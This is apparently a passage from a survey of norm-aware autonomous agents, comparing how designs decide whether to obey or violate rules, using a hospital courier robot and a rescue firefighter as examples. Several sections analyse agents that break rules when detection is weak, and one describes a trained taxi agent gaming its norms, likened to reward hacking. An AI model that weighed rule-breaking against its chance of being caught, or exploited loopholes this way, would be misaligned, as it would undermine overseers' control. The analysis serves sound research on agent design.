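The threshold depends on two assumptions in the formula. The first is that the robot delivers the box even if the enforcer catches it. If the enforcer would stop the robot before it reached the bed, entering would be worth 6(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and the threshold would drop to 0.375. The second is that the robot achieves nothing by obeying. If it can hand the box to a nurse at the door, and this is worth 4 because the medicine arrives late, then entering is better only when 6 − 10*p* is more than 4, so *p* must be below 0.2. A hospital could therefore reduce violations by giving robots a better way to obey, without changing the fine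 or the monitoring.

Because the enforcer makes its own decisions, *p* is the probability that it notices a violation multiplied by the probability that it punishes one it has noticed. If the program notices 80% of entries but punishes only half of those, *p* is 0.4 and the robot enters. Perfect detection would raise *p* only to 0.5, and the robot would still enter. To keep the robot out, the hospital would have to punish more consistently or raise the fine, to above 15 if *p* stays at 0.4.

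Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, objects to making the agent's decision depend on whether the enforcer intends to punish. On this view, an enforcer acts only after a violation, so it makes no sense for it to intend a punishment before it knows what the agent will do. This seems mistaken, because an enforcer can have a conditional intention to punish any robot that goes in, and a robot can predict this. The thesis instead proposes reasoned imitation, in which the agent complies if it has seen violators punished and refuses if it has seen them go free. The agent no longer has to guess at intentions, but a single case is enough to trigger each rule, so a robot that has seen one courier punished and another go free has grounds for both complying and refusing. Counting the cases would give it an estimate of *p*.

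### Strategies based on sanctions and rewards

Lopez y Lopez defines nine strategies for deciding whether to comply. Three of them, including reasoned imitation, depend on how other agents have behaved. The other six depend on the norm and the agent's own goals. The quarantine norm carries a sanction but no reward, and it conflicts with the delivery, so the six strategies divide evenly:

| Strategy | When the agent complies with a norm that conflicts with its goals | Courier at Ward 7 |
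|---|---|---|
| Social | Always | Stays out |
| Rebellious | Never | Enters |
| Fearful | If the norm carries any punishment | Stays out |
| Greedy | If the norm carries any reward | Enters |
| Pressured | If punishment would hinder more important goals than obedience would | Stays out, since 10 is more than 6 |
| Opportunistic | If the reward would benefit more important goals than obedience would hinder | Enters |

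Under the pressured and opportunistic strategies, an agent considers how a sanction or reward affects its own goals. In Lopez y Lopez's example, a mother promises her child a spinach pie for cleaning his room, but the promise has no effect if he doesn't like spinach. Likewise, a day out of service does not hinder the goals of a robot already due for a day of maintenance. A pressured robot in that position would enter Ward 7, while a fearful one would stay out because it checks only whether a punishment exists.

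A pressured agent may refuse a norm even when obeying it wouldn't conflict with any of its goals. Suppose the robot due for maintenance has no delivery for Ward 7, so the quarantine norm doesn't conflict with its goals. The robot still rejects the norm, because the punishment would not hurt it. Lopez y Lopez justifies this by saying that dealing with norms takes extra computation, and an agent needs a reason to do it.

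Designers can use different strategies for norms that conflict with the agent's goals and norms that don't. They can also combine strategies, as in the "selfish" agent, which is both pressured and opportunistic. According to the thesis, either a threat or a benefit is enough to make this agent comply, but the formal definition joins the two conditions with "and". A selfish agent built to that definition would have no instruction for the quarantine norm, which carries a punishment but no reward.

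All these strategies assume that enforcers always apply punishments and always give rewards, which Lopez y Lopez says keeps the model simple. In the calculation above, this means *p* = 1. Criado Pacheco criticises the model more broadly because its agents have no motive to comply if they know nothing about enforcement, although many norms carry neither a sanction nor a reward. The criticism holds for every strategy in the table except the social one, in which the agent complies without considering any reasons. Criado Pacheco's own architecture, n-BDI, instead computes how willing an agent is to comply.

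### Weighing whole plans

A decision about one norm can affect other goals and norms later. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, therefore have the agent compare complete plans. The agent generates every workable sequence of actions that achieves at least one of its goals, and works out which norms each sequence violates. It then scores each plan π:

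Utility(π) = (sum of the values of the goals π achieves) − (sum of the penalties for the norms π violates).

The agent may carry out any plan with the highest score. In one example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. A norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. By these figures, a plan that achieves both goals but builds the shelter too early is worth 25 + 18 − 5 = 38. A plan that achieves both and waits is worth 43, so the agent prefers to wait. But if waiting would mean giving up the camp, a plan that obeys the norm is worth only 25, so the agent builds early.

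Suppose the courier robot's penalty for entering Ward 7 is only 5, while the delivery is still worth 6. If the robot compares only these two numbers, entering is the better choice. But once it enters, it must disinfect or incur a penalty of 8, and disinfecting takes so long that it would miss a delivery to Ward 9 worth 4.

| Plan | Goals | Penalties | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Ward 7, then disinfect | 6 | 5 | 1 |
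| Enter Ward 7, skip disinfection, deliver to Ward 9 | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Skip Ward 7, deliver to Ward 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The best plan is to stay out, because entering has consequences that the simpler comparison omits. This method also handles contrary-to-duty obligations easily, since the duty to disinfect appears only in plans that include entering.

A plan must by definition achieve at least one goal, so an agent cannot choose to do nothing, even when every plan has a negative score. Suppose the fine is 10 again and the robot's only goal is the bedside delivery. Every plan that achieves this goal includes entry, so the highest available score is 6 − 10 = −4, and the robot goes in. A designer can prevent this by adding a modest goal that the robot can achieve lawfully, such as returning the box to the pharmacy.

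*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) likewise describes agents that consider their goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan, and that can violate a norm and accept the sanction. Shams and colleagues subtract each penalty in full, as if punishment were certain. Multiplying each penalty by the probability of punishment would add Boella and Lesmo's concern about the enforcer to their method.

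### Which procedures react to the numbers

The table below starts from a delivery worth 6, a fine of 10 and a 0.8 chance of punishment, then changes one number at a time. For plan scoring, the robot can also return the box to the pharmacy, which is worth 1.

| Procedure | Starting numbers | Chance falls to 0.3 | Delivery worth 12 | No fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoA, normative KGP | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
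| BOID, obligations before intentions | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| BOID, intentions before obligations | Enters | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Fearful | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out | Enters |
| Pressured | Stays out | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
| Plan scoring | Stays out | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
| Expected utility | Stays out | Enters | Enters | Enters |

Only the expected-utility robot reacts to the chance of punishment, so it is the most responsive of these agents, but its obedience also depends most on surveillance. The NoA and KGP robots follow the rule even if monitoring fails, but they also follow it when the medicine becomes twice as valuable.

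### Should artificial agents decide for themselves?

Early designers mostly built norm-governed agents to always comply. Lopez y Lopez's thesis summarises the reasons: if agents don't comply, a society becomes unpredictable, conflicts of interest may appear, and each agent may perform worse. Lopez y Lopez tested some of these claims in simulations with four kinds of agent: social, rebellious, selfish, and "social-selfish", which obey any norm that does not conflict with their goals and otherwise act selfishly. Each test ran for 500 steps, and the proportion of norms that conflicted with the agents' goals varied from none to all.

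When all the agents in a society were of one kind, rebellious agents achieved the smallest share of their goals, because nobody did anything for anyone else. Social agents did better than selfish ones. But in mixed societies, rebellious agents achieved more of their goals than the other agents, because they benefited from the others' obedience and gave nothing back. The simulation punished every violation, so weak detection doesn't explain their success. However, it drew the punishments at random from the same pool as the agents' goals, so a punishment wasn't necessarily greater than the gain from violating. The results show that free-riding can benefit an agent when sanctions are badly chosen, which is a reason to worry about agents that decide purely by their own advantage.

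Another objection is that weighing lets the robot break a prohibition whenever it gains more than the fine. The fine of 10 measures the robot's loss, not the harm to patients if it spreads the infection. If the hospital set the fine too low, a robot that calculates perfectly will still make the wrong choice. Alcaraz criticises an earlier framework, AJAR, on similar grounds. AJAR lets an agent trade ethical scores against success at its task, which Alcaraz considers acceptable for ethical compromises but not for norms, because compliance is an obligation rather than a negotiable preference.

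Defenders of norm autonomy reply that some violations are clearly right. Lopez y Lopez describes a robot lawnmower whose norms require it to avoid lakes, but which must veer towards one to avoid hitting a child. The norm protects the machine, and the child matters more. Conflicting norms are a second reason for norm autonomy, since an agent that must break one of two norms needs some way to choose. Alcaraz adds that it is sometimes better to violate a norm now, because complying would make a worse violation unavoidable later.

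These replies support something weaker than full norm autonomy. In each case, the agent breaks a norm to prevent a serious harm or to respect another norm. A designer could handle many such cases by adding norms and ranking them. If the lawnmower had the norm "do not hit people", ranked above the rule about lakes, it would never need to weigh a norm against its goal of finishing the lawn. If the hospital writes the patient's need for medicine as an obligation, the courier faces a conflict between two norms that the hospital can rank in advance. The case for giving agents more freedom depends on situations that nobody foresaw, in which the important consideration is missing from the list of norms. An agent that weighs consequences might still take that consideration into account, but only if its goals and values include it.

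### Limiting the agent's discretion

Microsoft has largely sided with the objectors. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's report that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

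A courier that followed this rule would turn back at the ward door and report that it could not deliver the box. This is a good policy if somebody reads the report in time to help the patient. It works less well when the task is itself an obligation. The vaccination centre in the earlier example may not waste doses or give them to ineligible patients. If its software stops in the evening, the thawed doses spoil, which violates the norm against waste.

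Another way to limit discretion is to train the agent to put norms first. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward received after each action. Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced and Alcaraz develops further, adds a second signal of −1 for each violation. For every action *a* in every state *s*, the agent learns to estimate the reward it can expect, *Q*R(*s*, *a*), and the violations it can expect, *Q*V(*s*, *a*). It then considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

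In Alcaraz's example, a taxi's customer is standing beside the road, near a car park. Stopping at once would bring an expected reward of 100 but violate the ban on stopping on the road. Driving to the car park at 70 km/h would bring 80 but break the speed limit. Driving there at 50 or 30 km/h would violate nothing and bring 60 or 40. The taxi drives at 50 km/h, the lawful option with the highest reward. No reward would make it stop on the road as long as it had a lawful alternative.

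If every action involves a violation, the agent picks the one with the fewest. This rule resolves conflicts between norms, but crudely unless the designer gives serious violations more weight. Without such weights, a courier that had to choose between entering an infected ward, which is one violation, and briefly blocking two doorways, which is two, would enter the ward.

Alcaraz also tests a more tolerant version, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the action worth 10. An agent with a margin of 0.3 takes the one worth 15, accepting a small risk of violation. In a simulated town, a taxi with a margin of one violation took a short cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict taxi, but committed one violation.

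The strict taxi performed well in another layout, scoring 77 when the highest possible score without a violation was 79. But in a variant where waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, it learned to wait until evening before picking anyone up. The norms allowed a taxi to exceed the speed limit if it had a passenger and was running late, and the simulation counted any evening trip as late, so waiting let the taxi speed without committing a violation. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well. If the hospital exempted overdue deliveries from the quarantine rule, a courier trained this way might learn to wait until its box was overdue. Putting norms strictly first does not prevent this, because the agent has technically obeyed them. Microsoft's ban on working around rules appears to cover such behaviour, but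 a training signal that counts only violations cannot detect it.

A human can also decide how strictly the agent should comply. In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025), a human controller can switch an agent between three modes. In Safe mode, the agent never takes an action that violates its norms, and it prefers actions that the norms explicitly permit. In Normal mode, it also avoids violations but prefers shorter plans. In Risky mode, it ignores the norms, although it does not try to break them.

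One example is a robot that collects gold, silver and iron from a grid of nine locations. A norm requires it to collect the ores in that order. In Safe mode it must also keep to low-risk locations, and in Normal mode it must avoid high-risk ones. In one scenario, the robot needed 14 actions in Safe mode, 12 in Normal and 7 in Risky. When the controller switched it from Safe to Normal after three actions and to Risky after seven, it finished in 10. The software checks each past action against the rules of the mode in force at the time, so switching back to Safe does not make earlier risky actions violations.

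This arrangement keeps the decision to violate with a person, who can take responsibility for it. But the switch applies to all the norms at once. The Risky mining robot ignored the required order of the ores as well as the norms about dangerous locations, and a courier switched to Risky mode for one urgent delivery would also be free to ignore the hospital's other rules. A separate switch for each norm would be safer, though the controller would have to know which norm was preventing the task. The controller must also act in time. In another scenario, the silver lay in a medium-risk location, and the Safe robot would have waited beside the empty gold site indefinitely if nobody had changed its mode.

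## What the assumption of full information covers

The decision procedures compared so far assume that the courier robot knows that Ward 7 is under quarantine, that driving in will get the box to the bedside, that the hospital's rule is in force, and what will happen if it breaks the rule. In a busy hospital, a robot could be wrong about any of these.

### The criticism

Criado and colleagues argue that earlier models placed norm-autonomous agents in a deterministic environment that the agents perceived with certainty. In such an environment, an act always has the same result in the same circumstances, and the agent is always right about those circumstances. Physical robots lack both advantages, because their wheels slip and their sensors misread signs. Criado and colleagues therefore call the earlier designs unsuitable, or even useless, for agents with a physical presence.

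They relate this to their objection to fixed procedures, such as blind obedience, a set order of priority between norms and desires, or a utility function written in advance. A designer who uses one has to know beforehand which decision is best in every circumstance. In their example of firefighters who must abandon risky rescues, the building and the positions of the victims differ from one rescue to the next, people disagree about what counts as risky, and a firefighter can't be sure what will happen after leaving or staying. A risk limit fixed in advance will probably be too low for some buildings and too high for others.

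In the 2012 thesis, Criado Pacheco separately criticises an assumption about institutions, the systems that monitor and enforce norms. Most research on implementing norms assumed that the institution fully observed a shared reality and so could detect every violation. Criado Pacheco considers this too strong for open systems, where an agent may answer to several institutions, some interactions are private, and the parties may interpret the same norm differently. An electronic institution, whose software carries every message, can check whether an agent has sent a forbidden message but not whether it has done something forbidden elsewhere. In the hospital, the network could catch a courier that messaged patients directly, but detecting a breach of a ban on entering Ward 7 depends on what the corridor logs record.

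### Four kinds of knowledge

Full information combines four kinds of knowledge, and an agent can lack any one of them while having the other three:

- **The facts that activate a norm.** The robot may not know whether Ward 7 is under quarantine, because the sign on the door is half covered or the announcement is an hour old.
- **The effects of acts.** The robot may drive in and find that the patient has gone for a scan. It may also break a rule it meant to keep, if it tries to stop at the door and slides over the threshold on a wet floor.
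- **The norms in force.** The hospital may have repealed the quarantine rule last night, or exempted urgent medicine from it.
- **Detection and sanction.** The robot may not know whether anybody reads the corridor logs, or what happens to offenders.

Criado and colleagues name the first two kinds, since "perceived with certainty" concerns the facts and "deterministic" concerns the effects. The other two belong on the list because they affect the same decision, although the critics treat them differently. Criado Pacheco complains that most designs take the validity of the agent's norms for granted, and gives ignorance of a norm as one reason an agent may violate it. But this complaint is about agents that can't learn new norms, and it doesn't settle what an agent should do when it half believes that a rule exists. On the fourth kind, the thesis criticizes assumptions about what the institution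 knows about the agents. Both works mostly set aside what an agent knows about the institution by assuming that enforcers always punish violations and reward obedience.

The four kinds also need different remedies. A better camera may show the robot whether Ward 7 has its quarantine tape up, but no camera will show that the hospital has repealed a rule. Complete ignorance of a norm is harder to repair than doubt about a fact, because the robot can assign a probability only to rules it has heard of.

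### Removing each kind in turn

The effect on the robot's decision is easy to calculate. As before, *v* = 6 is the value of the delivery, *s* = 10 is the fine, and *p* is the chance of punishment. Let *f* be the chance that the ward is under quarantine, *n* the chance that the rule is in force, and *g* the chance that entering gets the box to the patient. If these chances are independent, and the enforcer fines the robot without stopping it, the expected value of entering is

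*gv* − *fnps*.

The robot can instead hand the box to a nurse at the door, which is worth 4. In the table, the robot first has full information, with all four chances equal to 1, and is then unsure of one thing at a time. The last column gives the values for a robot that can't represent chances and has to answer yes or no.

| What the robot is unsure of | Value of entering | Value after answering yes or no |
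|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 − 10 = −4 | −4 |
| Whether the ward is under quarantine (*f* = 0.3) | 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3 | −4 or 6 |
| Whether entering delivers the box (*g* = 0.8) | 0.8 × 6 − 10 = −5.2 | −4 or −10 |
| Whether the rule is in force (*n* = 0.7) | 6 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 | −4 or 6 |
| Whether the enforcer will punish it (*p* = 0.5) | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 | −4 or 6 |

Entering is worth less than 4 in every row, so the robot should always stop at the door. But a robot that has to answer yes or no may still go in. If it rounds a 0.3 chance of quarantine down to "no quarantine", it values entry at 6 instead of 3. The same happens if it wrongly dismisses the rule or the enforcer. Doubt about the delivery makes no difference here, because the fine alone would keep the robot out.

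The result changes when the robot is unsure about both the quarantine and the punishment. With a 0.3 chance of quarantine and a 0.5 chance of punishment, entering is worth 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, which is slightly better than stopping at the door. A robot that allows for imperfect detection but must treat the quarantine as true or false values entering at 1 if it assumes the quarantine is real, so it stops at the door and loses half a point of expected value. If it assumes there is no quarantine, it values entering at 6 and goes in. That is the better choice by this calculation, but the robot overestimates the benefit and would enter even if detection were certain.

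Adding the third doubt, a 0.7 chance that the rule is in force, raises the value of entering to 4.95. Adding the fourth, a 0.8 chance of reaching the patient, lowers it to 3.75, so the robot should stop at the door after all. A designer who repairs only two or three of the four gaps can therefore make the model more realistic and still end up with a robot that makes the wrong choice.

These figures count only the robot's own gains and losses, and the four chances do not all affect the hospital in the same way. Suppose an entry during quarantine does 20 points of harm to patients. A 0.3 chance of quarantine lowers both the expected fine and the expected harm, which falls to 6. A 0.5 chance of detection halves the expected fine but leaves the expected harm at 6, because an infection spreads whether or not the logs record who carried it. The hospital would therefore want its robots to consider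 doubt about the facts, but has no such reason to want them to consider weak enforcement.

### What the earlier models assumed

Criado Pacheco compares nine earlier models by six capabilities, from representing norms to deciding whether to comply. Coping with uncertainty isn't one of the six, so the comparison doesn't show what each model assumed. The table below sorts the main models by the four kinds of knowledge. It includes EMIL, a framework whose agents learn norms by watching other agents, and n-BDI, the critics' own architecture. The entries for BOID follow its designers' paper, *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001), and most of the others follow the critics' descriptions.

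| Model | Facts | Effects of acts | Norms in force | Detection and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoA | Certain | Certain | Fixed in advance | Plays no part |
| Normative KGP | Certain | Certain | Come with the agent's role | Plays no part |
| BOID | Observations certain, other beliefs open to exceptions | One definite result per rule | Taken as valid | No separate component |
| Boella and Lesmo | Certain, according to the critics | Certain, according to the critics | Taken as given | Uncertain |
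| Lopez y Lopez | Certain | Certain | Announced by authorities | Certain |
| EMIL | Certain | Certain | Learned by observation | Not described |
| n-BDI | Held with degrees of certainty | Held with probabilities | Reported by expert agents | Certain by default |

No model in the table treats all four parts of the assumption as uncertain. Boella and Lesmo's agent and the EMIL agent each drop a different one. The NoA and KGP agents have a policy of obedience, so mistakes about enforcement don't affect whether they comply, but mistakes about facts can still lead them to break a rule. For example, a NoA courier that wrongly believes Ward 7 is open will drive in without intending to break a rule.

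### How far the criticism holds

Early in their article, Criado and colleagues direct this criticism at "the majority" of existing proposals, with BOID and EMIL as examples. That claim is easier to defend than the one they make by the end of their review, that all of the proposals assume a certain and deterministic environment.

Boella and Lesmo are the clearest exception, since they let the agent doubt that it will be punished. The article criticises them only for giving programmers too little detail, while the thesis credits them with treating enforcers as fallible. Their 2001 model is more realistic on this point than n-BDI, which assumes perfect enforcement "for simplicity". Criado and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent able to perceive the probability of punishment could use it. Criado Pacheco suggests that the agent could estimate that probability by counting how often violations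 lead to sanctions.

BOID is a less clear case. Broersen and colleagues say they designed it for an agent overloaded with input in a complex, noisy environment. Their list of possible conflicts begins with a clash between two beliefs. Someone has reason to believe the porch light is off, because they asked their daughter to turn it off, but it was on when they last saw it. The architecture also allows a belief component that outputs a probability distribution, so an agent built that way would not have to treat quarantine as simply true or false.

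The version they worked out in detail does less. It represents beliefs as plain propositions, and each calculation starts from a set of observations that no rule can override. Other beliefs are defaults. The courier could hold the rule "if a ward's lights are on, the ward is open" but set it aside after observing a quarantine sign on the door. If its camera has misread a cleaning notice as a quarantine sign, though, nothing in the calculation can correct the error, even if the robot has many reasons to doubt it. This version treats effects similarly. Beliefs override intentions, so a robot that learns that the lift is broken drops its plan to use it, but the version can't represent a lift that breaks down one time in five. The criticism therefore fits this detailed version of the BOID better than it fits the general design.

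Joseph and colleagues' coherence method is another partial exception, because it weakens the links between statements when the agent is less sure of them. Criado Pacheco discusses it as a way to accept norms rather than to decide whether to comply with them, so the critics may not have meant to include it.

The charge of assuming full information holds well against Lopez y Lopez. Criado and colleagues acknowledge that this was the only earlier proposal whose agents took their current circumstances into account, but those agents still had perfect knowledge of them. All the strategies except reasoned imitation also relied on punishments that never failed.

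The complaint about fixed procedures is separate from the complaint about assuming certainty, and weaker. The formula *gv* − *fnps* is a utility function written in advance, yet the robot's choice changes whenever one of the chances changes. The earlier utility functions were rigid because they had no place for such chances. The critics' own architecture also decides with formulas and a threshold that the designer sets beforehand. Criado Pacheco gives another reason to distrust fixed utilities, since an agent's goals may change or become unattainable. That is a fair objection to writing "6" into the program, but it would apply even if the robot knew every fact about the hospital.

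Some researchers had also worked on the limits of what institutions can observe. *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, by Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, discusses how to enforce norms and whether anyone can verify compliance, and proposes mechanisms that agent platforms would need. Criado Pacheco describes another approach, in which an arbiter hears both parties to a broken contract and weighs incomplete evidence about what happened. These examples are compatible with a charge against "the great majority" of work, but they show that the problem was familiar. The thesis does not solve it either. Its enforcement system, MaNEA, works from events that the software platform records, and the thesis leaves norms about conduct outside the institution's view to future work.

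### When the assumption is reasonable

Full information is a useful and defensible idealisation for designing and checking norms. When a hospital tests its rules for conflicts, each situation it considers specifies whether the ward is under quarantine. The robot's beliefs do not affect this test, because better sensors can't remove a conflict between rules that exists even when every fact is known. The idealisation also helps to locate faults. If a robot with perfect information makes a bad choice, the problem must lie in the norms, the values or the decision procedure.

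Researchers can also relax an idealisation later, once they understand the simple case. Criado Pacheco describes how Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge did this with a related assumption, that every agent obeys the norms. They first measured how useful a set of norms is under that assumption. A year later they studied whether a set of norms is robust, meaning that the system would still achieve its goals if some agents disobeyed.

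The designer can also use the full-information case to measure the value of finding out the truth. Suppose the chance of quarantine is 0.3 and punishment is certain, so the robot stops at the door and gets 4. If it could first find out whether the ward was quarantined, it would enter when the ward was open and stop at the door when it wasn't, for an expected value of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, a gain of 1.4. The robot should wait for a reply from the infection-control office if the delay lowers the expected value by less than 1.4, and the hospital can use the same figure to decide whether a better sensor is worth its price.

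None of this justifies installing a robot that behaves as if it had full information. The assumption is harmless in a running system only under certain conditions, one of which is that the software itself creates the relevant facts. In an online auction, bidding is closed once the platform records it as closed, so an agent that reads the platform's current record can't be mistaken about whether bidding is closed. The platform also receives every bid, so it can detect every late one. Part of the hospital's rule works the same way, because Ward 7 is officially under quarantine once the infection-control office has recorded the quarantine. A courier connected to that record doesn't need to estimate the probability that the ward is under quarantine, but it still needs to estimate the probability that the floor by the door is wet.

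The assumption is also harmless if no plausible answer would change the decision. For the robot with a 0.3 chance of quarantine and a 0.5 chance of punishment, entering was worth 4.5. It was worth 1 if the robot had to assume there was a quarantine, and 6 if it had to assume there was none. If no nurse is available and the robot can only take the box back to the pharmacy, which gains it nothing, entering is better in all three cases. If a nurse is at the door, rounding the chance of quarantine to yes or no can change what the robot does. A designer can find such cases by varying each chance over its realistic range and checking whether the robot's choice changes. The check is less reliable for the norms in force, since it covers only the rules that the designer thought to include.

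## Reasoning about norms with degrees of belief

A courier robot that is 30% sure Ward 7 is under quarantine can make mistakes if its program forces it to treat the quarantine as either true or false. Criado and colleagues designed the n-BDI architecture, a normative version of BDI, so that an agent can keep the 0.3 and reason with it. They started from a graded BDI design by Casali, Godo and Sierra, in which every belief, desire and intention carries a number between 0 and 1, and added two stores for norms.

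### Five stores and the rules between them

Their running example is the firefighter who must abandon risky rescues, and who is now leading victims out of a burning building. At one moment during the rescue, the firefighter's five stores contain the following:

| Store | What the number means | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Certainty | This rescue is risky (0.5). If I leave, I survive (0.5). If I stay, I save another victim (0.25). I am acting as a firefighter (1). |
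| Desires | Strength of preference | The victims survive (1). I survive (1). |
| Intentions | Strength of intention | Continue the rescue (1). |
| Norms | Salience | Abandon risky rescues (0.64). |
| Instances | Relevance | Abandon this rescue (0.32). |

The norm store holds norm records, and the instance store holds the versions that apply to a particular agent and situation. Bridge rules are inference rules that take premises from some stores and add a conclusion to another. For example, if the norm store contains the rule about risky rescues, and the belief store contains the beliefs that this rescue is risky and that the agent is a firefighter, a bridge rule adds an instance of that rule to the instance store.

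The agent applies its bridge rules in three phases. During perception it updates its beliefs, norms and instances. During deliberation it decides which instances to obey and turns each of those into a desire. In the third phase it forms intentions from its desires and beliefs, and acts on those intentions.

A norm therefore influences action only through a desire. A strong desire can produce a new intention, while a weak one may only help the agent choose between plans for something it wants more. A courier with a slight desire to stay out of Ward 7 might still deliver the box, but hand it to a nurse at the door instead of driving to the bedside.

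### Combining the experts' opinions

Salience is how active and important a norm is within a group and context. An n-BDI agent gets salience ratings from expert agents rather than estimating salience from its own observations. For the firefighter, the experts might be an instructor, the head of the fire station and the leader of the brigade. The agent ignores any message whose validity falls below a set threshold, as it might if the message came over an insecure channel. A new rating from an expert replaces that expert's old one.

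The agent gives less weight to experts who disagree with the rest. If expert *j* gives the rating ρ*j*, the expert's reliability is

*r**j* = 1 − (the average distance between ρ*j* and the other experts' ratings),

and the salience is the average of the ratings, weighted by reliability. The firefighter's experts give 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The rating of 0.75 differs from the other two by 0.55 and 0.05, which is 0.3 on average, so its reliability is 0.7. The other two experts get 0.425 and 0.675. Multiplying each rating by its expert's reliability gives 0.525, 0.085 and 0.54. These products add up to 1.15 and the reliabilities to 1.8, so the salience is

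1.15 / 1.8 ≈ 0.64.

A plain average would be 0.58, so the method discounts the dissenter only mildly.

It also assumes that the majority is right, which causes trouble when a norm is repealed. Experts report a repeal by sending a salience of 0. Suppose the expert who gave 0.2 is the first to hear that the fire service has abolished the norm, and sends 0. That expert's reliability drops to 0.225 and the combined salience rises to 0.65, so the firefighter takes the norm slightly more seriously until the other experts hear of the repeal too.

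### From salience to a desire to leave

To find out how relevant the norm is to this rescue, the agent multiplies the salience by its certainty that the activation condition holds and its certainty that it plays the role the norm addresses:

0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.

Criado and colleagues justify multiplying the three factors by assuming that they are independent, since the probability that independent events all occur is the product of their probabilities. But salience measures how important a norm is, which is not the probability of an event. In an earlier version of the architecture, the number attached to a norm had an even less definite meaning. *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, allowed it to represent the reputation of whoever reported the norm, how widely agents accept the norm, or the norm's expected utility. It is also doubtful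 that the factors are independent. During an outbreak, hospital staff would probably attach more importance to the quarantine rule, and more wards would be under quarantine.

When the agent comes to believe that an instance has expired, it subtracts its certainty from the relevance, with a minimum of zero. This can cancel a norm too early. If the firefighter is 0.4 certain that the fire is out, the relevance falls from 0.32 to 0, and the agent drops the norm even though it still thinks the building is more likely than not to be burning. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.6 instead would have left about 0.19. The architecture permits other ways of combining the two numbers, so a designer could easily make this change.

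The agent next calculates its willingness to comply. It lists the outcomes it expects if it obeys and if it violates the norm, each with a probability *p* and a desirability *d* between −1 and 1. Then

willingness = (Σ*pd* / Σ*p* for obeying) − (Σ*pd* / Σ*p* for violating).

If the firefighter obeys, it certainly abandons the rescue, which it neither likes nor dislikes in itself, and it has a 0.5 chance of surviving, which it wants fully. If it violates the norm, it certainly continues, which is again neutral, and it has a 0.25 chance of saving another victim, which it also wants fully. So

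willingness = 0.5/1.5 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13.

The agent adopts the norm's content as a desire only if its willingness exceeds a compliance threshold, here 0.05. The strength of the new desire to leave is relevance times willingness, 0.32 × 0.13 ≈ 0.04. (The paper misprints 0.13 as 0.01 here, but its result is correct.) Because the firefighter has a plan for leaving, it drops its intention to continue and heads for the door.

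The norm in this example carries no sanction or reward. The firefighter obeys because of what it expects to happen if it leaves or stays. The architecture can therefore explain compliance in a case where an agent using Lopez y Lopez's pressured or opportunistic strategies would have no motive to comply.

### Where doubt fails to affect the decision

The compliance threshold applies only to willingness. The firefighter's 0.5 certainty that the rescue is risky affects the relevance, and therefore the strength of the desire, but not whether the agent forms the desire. If the certainty were 0.05, willingness would still be 0.13 and the firefighter would still want to leave, with a strength of about 0.004. With a certainty of 1, the strength would be about 0.09. It isn't clear how much the strength matters, since in the example a desire of 0.04 overturns an intention of 1.

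Expected utility treats the same doubt differently. In the courier's earlier calculation, lowering the chance of quarantine from 1 to 0.3 raised the value of entering Ward 7 from −4 to 3, because it reduced the expected fine but not the value of the delivery. In n-BDI, doubt about the quarantine shrinks the whole balance of reasons, including the value of the delivery, so it can weaken the case for obeying but can't reverse it. A courier that would choose to obey if it were certain of the quarantine therefore also forms a desire to obey when it only faintly suspects one.

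A designer could apply the threshold to the product of relevance and willingness. This would stop faint suspicions from producing desires, but it would also stop norms of low salience from doing so. Multiplying the sanction by the chance that the norm applies would be closer to expected utility, because the robot would weigh a fine by how likely it thought it was to deserve one.

The averages in the willingness formula have another odd effect. Suppose the fire service starts giving a medal to firefighters who obey, and this firefighter doesn't care about medals. The medal is an outcome of obeying with probability 1 and desirability 0, so the average for obeying falls from 0.5/1.5 to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Willingness falls from 0.13 to 0, which means a reward the firefighter doesn't value has removed the whole motive to comply. If the formula added up *pd* without dividing by the probabilities,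 willingness would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 with or without the medal.

The architecture also assumes that an agent that chooses to obey a norm will succeed. The definition assigns probability 1 to the act the norm requires, so it cannot represent a courier that tries to stop at the ward door but slides over the threshold.

### The rescue simulation

Criado and colleagues tested n-BDI in a simulated building, a square grid with one door. The simulation placed victims at random and started the firefighter at the door. One square was burning at the start, and another caught fire at every step. The firefighter died if the flames cut off every path to the door. The researchers varied the width of the grid from 3 to 10 squares, as well as the width of the door and the number of victims, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination.

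They compared five firefighters. The non-normative one wandered in search of victims and never gave up. The fixed-threshold one abandoned the rescue when the share of neighbouring squares on fire exceeded a set limit. The other three were n-BDI agents with different desires. The empathetic agent assigned a desirability of 1 to both its own life and the victims' lives. The coward assigned only 0.5 to the victims' lives, and the brave agent assigned only 0.5 to its own.

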